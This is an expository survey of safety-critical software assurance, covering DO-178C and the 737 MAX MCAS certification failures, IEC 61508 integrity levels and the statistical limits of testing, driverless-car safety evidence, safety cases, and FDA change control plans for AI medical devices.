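Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out. A programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, and nobody can count such failures before finding the error. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how carefully engineers developed and checked the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, a US aviation standards body. Its five levels correspond to the worst effect the software could have.

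| Level | Worst effect | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, one test that sets off the alarm is enough to run every statement. Level B requires a second test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A requires a third, because engineers must show that altitude and wheel position can each change the result on their own.

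Independence here means that someone other than the author does the check. At levels A and B, a second person must verify that the code matches its detailed requirements, whereas at level C the programmer may do it. The second person may work for the same company, so this is a much weaker safeguard than an external auditor.

The standard also depends on a correct severity rating and sound system requirements. If engineers rate a catastrophic failure as major, the programmers can meet every objective for level C and still do less than the failure calls for. Similarly, software that correctly implements its requirements will act on a faulty sensor's readings if the requirements allow it.

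### Why manufacturers check their own designs

US law lets the FAA delegate parts of certification to private individuals and companies. Under the Organization Designation Authorization program, Boeing employees known as unit members examine evidence and make compliance findings for the FAA, while Boeing pays them.

The case for delegation rests on expertise and workload. An airliner programme produces an enormous number of documents, and the people who best understand a new wing or engine often work for the company that designed it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA would have had to hire many more specialists, probably from manufacturers, to do all the work itself. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form. US airlines had lost only one passenger in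 an accident in more than ten years, which is good evidence that the system as a whole worked, but not of how much delegation contributed.

Unit members may not be impartial, because they depend on the company whose work they judge. In Gujarat, auditors only hoped that the plants would hire them again, and many still invented readings. Boeing's unit members had more at stake because they were employees whose salaries and careers depended on the company. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on them, and the FAA had already demanded corrective action after its own interviews.

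Delegation can also leave the regulator without enough knowledge to supervise. The FAA office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new to the work. Unit members had to try to resolve difficulties inside Boeing first, and could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify an agreed method. The FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents for a flight-control function called MCAS, then delegated those too.

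### A small correction becomes a large one

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. The engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. At first MCAS activated only at high speed, in manoeuvres airline pilots seldom fly, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

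Boeing studied what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and rated this failure as major within the normal range of flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review also describes a hazardous rating, for which the limit is 1 in 10 million per hour. Boeing met this limit partly by assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The reviewers objected that Boeing had taken the 1 in 1,000 figure from guidance for choosing flight tests, which the FAA had not intended for this purpose.

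Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect at these speeds, so Boeing raised the MCAS limit to about 2.5 degrees, roughly four times the original. Pilots tried the change in a simulator, and Boeing kept the existing severity rating. It also decided not to revise its written safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the later versions of the MCAS requirements, including the one the FAA certified.

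### Four seconds to respond

Boeing's rating depended on pilots noticing the unwanted movement and promptly correcting it. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow one second to recognise certain malfunctions and three more before responding. Manufacturers apparently used this guidance to predict that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so Boeing expected the stabiliser to move little more than one degree before the pilots intervened. Without intervention, it could move the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

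The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance's assumption that pilots respond to a fault within four seconds. Unlike test pilots, who know which fault is coming, airline pilots on an ordinary flight don't expect one. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

The simulator tests also made the fault easier to recognise. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might trigger it. The pilots did not face the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, which include a control column that shakes to warn of a stall and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test the response to the movement, whatever its cause. But in the real failure, pilots had to recognise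 the movement amid these other effects, which were much of the difficulty.

Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS activated again five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one because it assumed that the crew would fully undo each movement before the next. If the crew did not, the nose-down movements could add up.

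### One sensor

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare it with the other. A false high reading from one sensor alone could therefore activate MCAS. The ban on single failures applied only to those with catastrophic effects, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would keep a false activation from becoming catastrophic. FAA (2021), the agency's account of its review before the MAX returned to service, lists reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

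The approval process made this dependence easy to miss. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so they were neither changed parts nor parts affected by the change. But they affected MCAS, and a sensor fault that earlier crews could handle now also moved the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that future reviews also cover parts that affect a change.

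Boeing's analysis of combined failures had the same gap. It covered the worst case for the sensors, in which one stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, because this case was already rated catastrophic, the highest rating. But MCAS made the milder case of a single false reading much more dangerous.

### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off in Indonesia with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The column began to shake, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain cut electric power to the stabiliser. When he restored it, the problem returned, so he cut it again and completed the flight. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered all but the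 last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX gave a reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The pilots partly reversed the first MCAS movement, countered the second and apparently cut power to the stabiliser. But the nose was still trimmed down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. Without power, pilots have to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel, which gets harder as speed and trim error increase. The power seems to have been back on shortly before the crash. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

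The first Lion Air crew showed that pilots could survive the failure. Boeing had assumed that ordinary crews would recognise it at once, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as the safety assessment assumed. The Ethiopian crew took one of the steps Boeing had relied on, but it was not enough because the aircraft was still badly out of trim.

### Who knew about the change

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already existed on a military tanker. The reviewers thought it should have counted as new because the MAX version differed in important ways and used the stabiliser for a purpose the rule-writers had not foreseen.

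FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the 2016 change, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not, Courthouse News reported. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing did not submit certification documents that described the increase in MCAS's power. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, so neither the FAA board that assessed their training nor most pilots were fully aware of it. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the change. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

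Delegation was only part of the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even a careful reader of Boeing's submissions would not have learned key details of MCAS, such as its inputs and the limits of its power. The description was scattered across revised documents for the previous 737. The hazard assessment reached the FAA too late to influence the design and did not include the detailed assumptions behind it. The reviewers nevertheless believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, because an engineer explaining the whole function to an outsider would have had to say which sensor it used and what happened if that sensor failed.

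A later report by the DOT inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, although the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS assessments until after the first crash. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, went further. It accused the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency served the company it was supposed to regulate, and argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the system fundamentally flawed. One can accept much of the second claim without accepting the first, because the evidence that the aircraft met the rule's limit on the probability of a catastrophe rested on an assumption about pilots that nobody had properly tested.

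### Reform and the return of delegation

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing's revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and can no longer overpower the pilots' control column. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during this second approval, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The first approval had not measured these reaction times.

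In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and about later changes to that system. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve each member of the manufacturer's certification unit, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with the unit's work. Following another instruction in the Act, the FAA's 2024 guidance asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilot response times. It also asks them to verify, with help from human-factors specialists, that crews will recognise a failure and can respond in time. But an analyst who is satisfied on these points may still assume that the crew will succeed.

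The law also set a deadline of December 2022 for approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Congress later lifted the deadline for the last two versions of the MAX, in return for safety improvements across the fleet.

Boeing's unit members still make compliance findings. An expert panel required by the law reported in 2024 that a reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against them, but that managers could still do so through pay and the order of layoffs. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. Separately, the FAA had taken back the job of certifying that each newly built MAX and 787 matched its approved design and was safe to fly. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, and the two began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

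### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is poorly suited to machine learning. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it serves, but they cannot do this for any of the millions of numbers in a neural network. The test-coverage criteria also lose most of their meaning, because a network performs much the same arithmetic on every input. A single image of a runway may run nearly all the code without showing whether the network would recognise another runway in fog.

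The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to supplement the software rules with "learning assurance". The developer would define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and measure how well the model performs on data not used in training. The developer would also give users an adequate explanation of the system's output and monitor the system in service. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules based on this work, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. As elsewhere in aviation, more evidence would be required where a failure could be more severe.

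In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and adapting existing safety rules where possible. Both agencies hope to draw on a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committees began work in 2019, and the standard was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Its first version focuses on models that developers train before installation.

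EASA's 2024 guidance likewise covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and treats the second as a separate, harder problem. Neither agency has set out a general route for approving an airliner system that learns in flight. A manufacturer may use data from aircraft in service to train a better model on the ground, but the new model is a change to the approved design, so the manufacturer must show that it complies before installing it.

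## Safety-critical software: integrity levels, safety cases and the limits of testing

Engineers outside aviation also have to approve software that could kill people, such as the programs that shut down a chemical plant or keep two trains apart. Many follow IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Like DO-178C, it requires more work where a failure would do more harm. But engineers who use IEC 61508 start from a numerical failure rate, which looks much more like an outcome criterion.

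### From a tolerable risk to an integrity level

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every five years. A relief valve deals with this 99 times out of 100, which leaves one dangerous event every 500 years. If the company and its regulator will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 100,000 years, an automatic shutdown system may fail in at most 1 in 200 of the remaining events. IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels, and 1 in 200 falls in level 2. For a system that works continuously, such as one that controls a train's speed, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

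| Level | Acceptable chance of failure each time the system is needed | Acceptable rate of dangerous failures in continuous use | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours | A separate person |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours | A separate person or department |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours | A separate department or organisation |
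| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours | A separate organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the more independent assessor is for designs that are complex, new or unfamiliar to the developer.

The standard also lists techniques for each stage of development and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each integrity level. It makes no recommendation about formal methods, which describe in mathematical notation what the software must do, at level 1, but highly recommends them at level 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must give reasons and get the assessor's agreement.

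For hardware, engineers can support a claimed failure rate with records of how often valves and relays wear out. Software does not wear out, so a developer normally meets the software requirements for a level by using the methods listed for it. A team that follows every method for level 3 has done what a committee of experts considered appropriate for software that needs a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or better, but it has not measured whether its software achieves that rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at level 4, in which testers estimate the failure rate from a statistical sample of realistic inputs. But another part of the standard states that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

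A developer might cite earlier products made with the same methods as evidence that a new one is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much this helps in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If all n earlier products were reliable enough, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. This estimate is generous because it treats every project as equally difficult, and few development methods have ten successes confirmed with data.

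### A billion hours of testing

Under the zero-failure bound, confirming that software meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours would take about 342,000 years of nonstop testing on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see even one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli noted that such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

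Engineers had hoped to shorten this testing by predicting a program's reliability from its debugging history. They test the program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

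The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in Butler and Finelli's example falls to 1.3 years. This helps with systems such as emergency shutdowns, if testers can reproduce realistic emergencies and know the correct response to each, but not with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

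Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They assumed an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a program run for T hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give even odds that the system will run another 1,000 without one. The observer must see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more. An observer who already has a favourable opinion of the system needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one example, an engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins.

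Neither paper proves that software cannot be this reliable. American telephone exchanges, which ran complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year for a long time. But people learned this from years of use in many exchanges, and a licensing authority has to decide before such a record exists.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Human drivers cause deaths far more often than once in a billion hours, so a fleet of cars can gather useful evidence much sooner. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to provide it. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence,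 that their death rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before driverless cars went into service.

Fleets have since grown much larger. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It drove more than 90 million of those miles in four of the areas during the first half of 2026, judging by the end-of-2025 total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

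The total almost equals Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. This death counts whether or not the Waymo was at fault, because the human rate also includes deaths that the surviving drivers did not cause. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately. Its comparison also leaves out motorways and covers cities with little snow, so the national death rate is an imperfect benchmark.

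Injuries are common enough to compare directly. The newest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that its cars were involved in 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes. It found 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

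Researchers outside Waymo reached a similar result. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

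The IIHS result is based on only 64 crashes and on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Still, two groups counted crashes in different ways and both found about 80% fewer injury crashes. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of road. The evidence about deaths is less direct, because it depends on the assumption that deaths fall along with serious injuries and on simulations in which Waymo's software avoided most or all of a set of real fatal crashes.

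The results apply only to Waymo. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system passed six of 14 tests of driving competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. An independent tester can establish within a few thousand miles that a system is this bad, but needs hundreds of millions of miles to establish that a good one causes few deaths.

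### What a software update does to the record

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company combines the miles because dividing them would leave too few for each version, and it notes that researchers do the same when they study other safety technology. This is reasonable for measuring the cars' effect so far, but the old miles support a decision about next month's version only if the new software is at least as safe as the old.

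A small change to software can undo a long record of reliable operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. On 15 January 1990, an error in a recent software upgrade disabled much of AT&T's long-distance telephone network for about nine hours, equal to 180 years of downtime at the allowed three minutes a year.

If an auditor counts only the miles driven by the current version of the software, updates most weaken the evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every six weeks and drove 20 million miles with each version. Driving that distance without a death would rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Human drivers would have about four serious-injury crashes in that distance, so a version with none would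 just pass as safer at 95% confidence. They would have about 75 crashes causing injuries of any kind, enough for the auditor to detect even a moderate improvement.

Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues later worked on conservative Bayesian methods, which can make part of the older evidence usable again. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, the assessor gives every possible failure rate a probability before the test and revises these probabilities afterwards. Hardly anyone could justify such a detailed opinion. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, and the remaining probabilities are set as unfavourably as those beliefs allow.

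For example, suppose the old version has an excellent record and engineers have reviewed every change. The assessor is 90% confident that the new version's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable assumption is that it is exactly a tenth if the assessor is right, and slightly above the human rate if the assessor is wrong. The chance of driving 76 million miles without a death is then 92% if the assessor is right and 44% if not. After such a run, the probability that the new version is safer than human drivers is

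(0.9 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 0.95.

Starting out 90% confident cuts the required distance from 275 million miles to 76 million. But if the assessor starts out only 50% confident, the same calculation requires 300 million miles, so the older evidence doesn't reduce the distance at all. A dispute about the new version is therefore mostly about whether the 90% is justified. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, eight successful updates out of eight would justify it, but only if someone knows that all eight succeeded. Establishing that for deaths again takes more miles than any one version drives.

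A change in driving conditions can weaken old evidence even if the software stays the same. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give the example of a camera system that fails more often in heavy rain, which a single failure rate based mostly on dry days would hide. Their method estimates the rate separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, then weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs. They tried it on a model that detects people and vehicles in road images and found weak spots and gaps in the data that the single rate concealed. They also accept that engineers usually lack complete statistical evidence for a whole system, so safety cases combine numbers for some components with reasoning about the rest.

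### A small safety case

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The writer should also state what has to be true for the evidence to support the claim. The method has since spread to railways, military equipment and driverless cars. Waymo uses a safety case, instead of its crash record, to argue that a new version is ready for the road.

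The operator of a driverless shuttle that carries goods around a warehouse might claim that the shuttle will hit a person less than once in 50 years, and support this with three smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People step into the shuttle's path at most 200 times a year | Cameras recorded 80 cases in six months | The layout and the number of staff stay the same |
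| The shuttle fails to stop at most once in 10,000 times | It stopped in all 30,000 tests with a moving dummy | The shuttle's sensor detects people as reliably as it detects the dummy |
| The shuttle runs the software that the operator tested | A weekly check compares the two versions | Nobody can alter both the software and the reference copy |

The argument is that 200 cases a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, give 0.02 collisions a year, or one in 50 years. Because the emergency stop seldom has to act, an automatic rig running one test a minute can complete the 30,000 tests in three weeks.

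An assessor could check the arithmetic and the test records in an afternoon, but should spend longer on the assumptions. Suppose the dummy always stood upright, but in 1% of real cases the person is kneeling to pick something up, below the sensor's beam. The shuttle would hit someone twice a year, 100 times as often as the operator claims. Another 30,000 tests with the same dummy would not reveal the problem. The operator would also have to revisit the argument after a change to the shuttle or the warehouse. Some developers now propose to update parts of a safety case automatically during operation.

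### The Nimrod and the paperwork problem

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find such dangers.

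Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished the job.

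Haddon-Cave's criticism applies to more than one careless project. A company usually writes a safety case because it wants permission to operate something, so its staff look for evidence that the system is safe and can stop once they have enough to fill the document. A long, technical document also discourages readers from questioning it. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate the equipment, and calling them "risk cases" to remind the writers to look for risks.

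One remedy is to make writers record their doubts. In Assurance 2.0, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask them to list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and explain how they dealt with each. For the shuttle, "the sensor may miss a kneeling person" would be a defeater, and the operator would have to test for it or leave it visibly unresolved. This makes known problems harder to ignore, but someone still has to think of each defeater.

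Another proposal is to estimate how confident a reader should be in each claim. For the shuttle, the statistics leave a 5% doubt about how often people step into its path and another 5% about how often it fails to stop. If the assessor adds a 2% doubt about the software check, the total is at most 12%, so confidence in the main claim is at least 88%. But this calculation takes the assumption about the dummy for granted, and any estimate of the doubt about that assumption would be largely a guess. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. The estimates are more useful for showing which claim needs more evidence than for deciding whether the system is safe enough.

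Having an outsider challenge the safety case addresses the writer's motive more directly, provided that the outsider also has time, access to the engineers and enough authority to delay approval. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, which was a separate organisation, as IEC 61508 requires for level 4. But Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported approval of the safety case without properly checking BAE's work.

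## Medical AI: approving future changes in advance

A safety case describes a system at one moment, and any later update may undermine part of the argument. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek approval for some updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make to an AI device, the tests each change must pass and the results required to pass them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without seeking authorisation again.

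### When a change needs a new submission

Manufacturers reach the US market by three main routes. For 510(k) clearance, they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

A manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one before making a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, for which generally any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs the FDA's agreement. Like a reactor operator under 10 CFR 50.59, the manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change requires a submission.

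This rule is awkward for AI because a manufacturer can keep improving a model by retraining it on new data, and each version may behave differently enough to need a submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed change control plans in 2019 and Congress authorised them in 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a change now does not need a new submission if it is consistent with an authorised plan. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA may have it seized.

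### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued this nonbinding guidance in August 2025.

The plan starts with a description of modifications, a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, the manufacturer might retrain the model to make it more accurate, or make the device work with another brand of scanner. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

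The modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. Developers must not use the test data during development, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file.

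Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original guards against the gradual drift that the nuclear rule permits. Suppose the share of disease cases a new version detects is allowed to fall by up to 10 percentage points, and each update lowers it by 3. In a large enough test, every update would pass against its predecessor, but the fourth would fail against the original because the total loss would be 12 points.

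### Fibresolve, from version 1 to version 2

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It reports either that a scan suggests the disease or that the result is inconclusive. Doctors consider this result with other evidence before resorting to invasive tests such as a biopsy.

The FDA authorised version 1 of Imvaria's device in 2024. In November 2025 it cleared a plan that allows three types of change: a different model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results (FDA, 2025). Imvaria made two of these types of change for version 2. It added a second model that uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these three patient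 details is missing, the device uses version 1 instead.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how version 2 performed. The team, which includes Imvaria staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device does not flag.

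| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fixed floor | Largest acceptable drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | 30% | 10 points |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | 80% | 10 points |

For version 2 to pass, its test results had to rule out a drop of 10 points or more, and they did. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and the one for specificity from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. If version 2 had failed, Imvaria would have had to keep version 1 in use or make a new submission.

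The test gives good evidence that version 2 is not much worse on these patients, but only weak evidence that it is better. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If both versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

A ten-point margin is also generous for a device that finds 41% of cases. In a large enough test, a version with 32% sensitivity could stay within the margin and above the fixed floor while finding over a fifth fewer cases than version 1.

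The choice of patients is a bigger problem. Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, but the FDA had already judged version 1 on these patients and had doubts about the data. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* warned that the results might not hold for modern equipment. The agency also disagreed with the study's main criteria, which favoured the device by comparing sensitivity and specificity with different benchmarks. It therefore required Imvaria to study the device on modern scans after approval.

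The published test of version 2 included no modern scans, and more than half of its 300 scans were too coarse for the device's approved use. On the 137 suitable scans, version 2 detected 23 of 40 cases and version 1 detected 22. A plan that reuses the original test therefore carries its weaknesses over to later versions.

### Learning inside the device

People at Imvaria built version 2 and tested it before release. A device with continuous learning would update its own model during use. The FDA's guidance covers both kinds of update, but for automatic updates the agency promises only to consider a plan. The manufacturer must specify which changes happen automatically, how often, and whether every copy of the device gets the same ones. The FDA also suggests firm limits on what automatic updates can change.

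In practice, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan for future changes does not give manufacturers blanket permission to let a model learn autonomously or to replace it.

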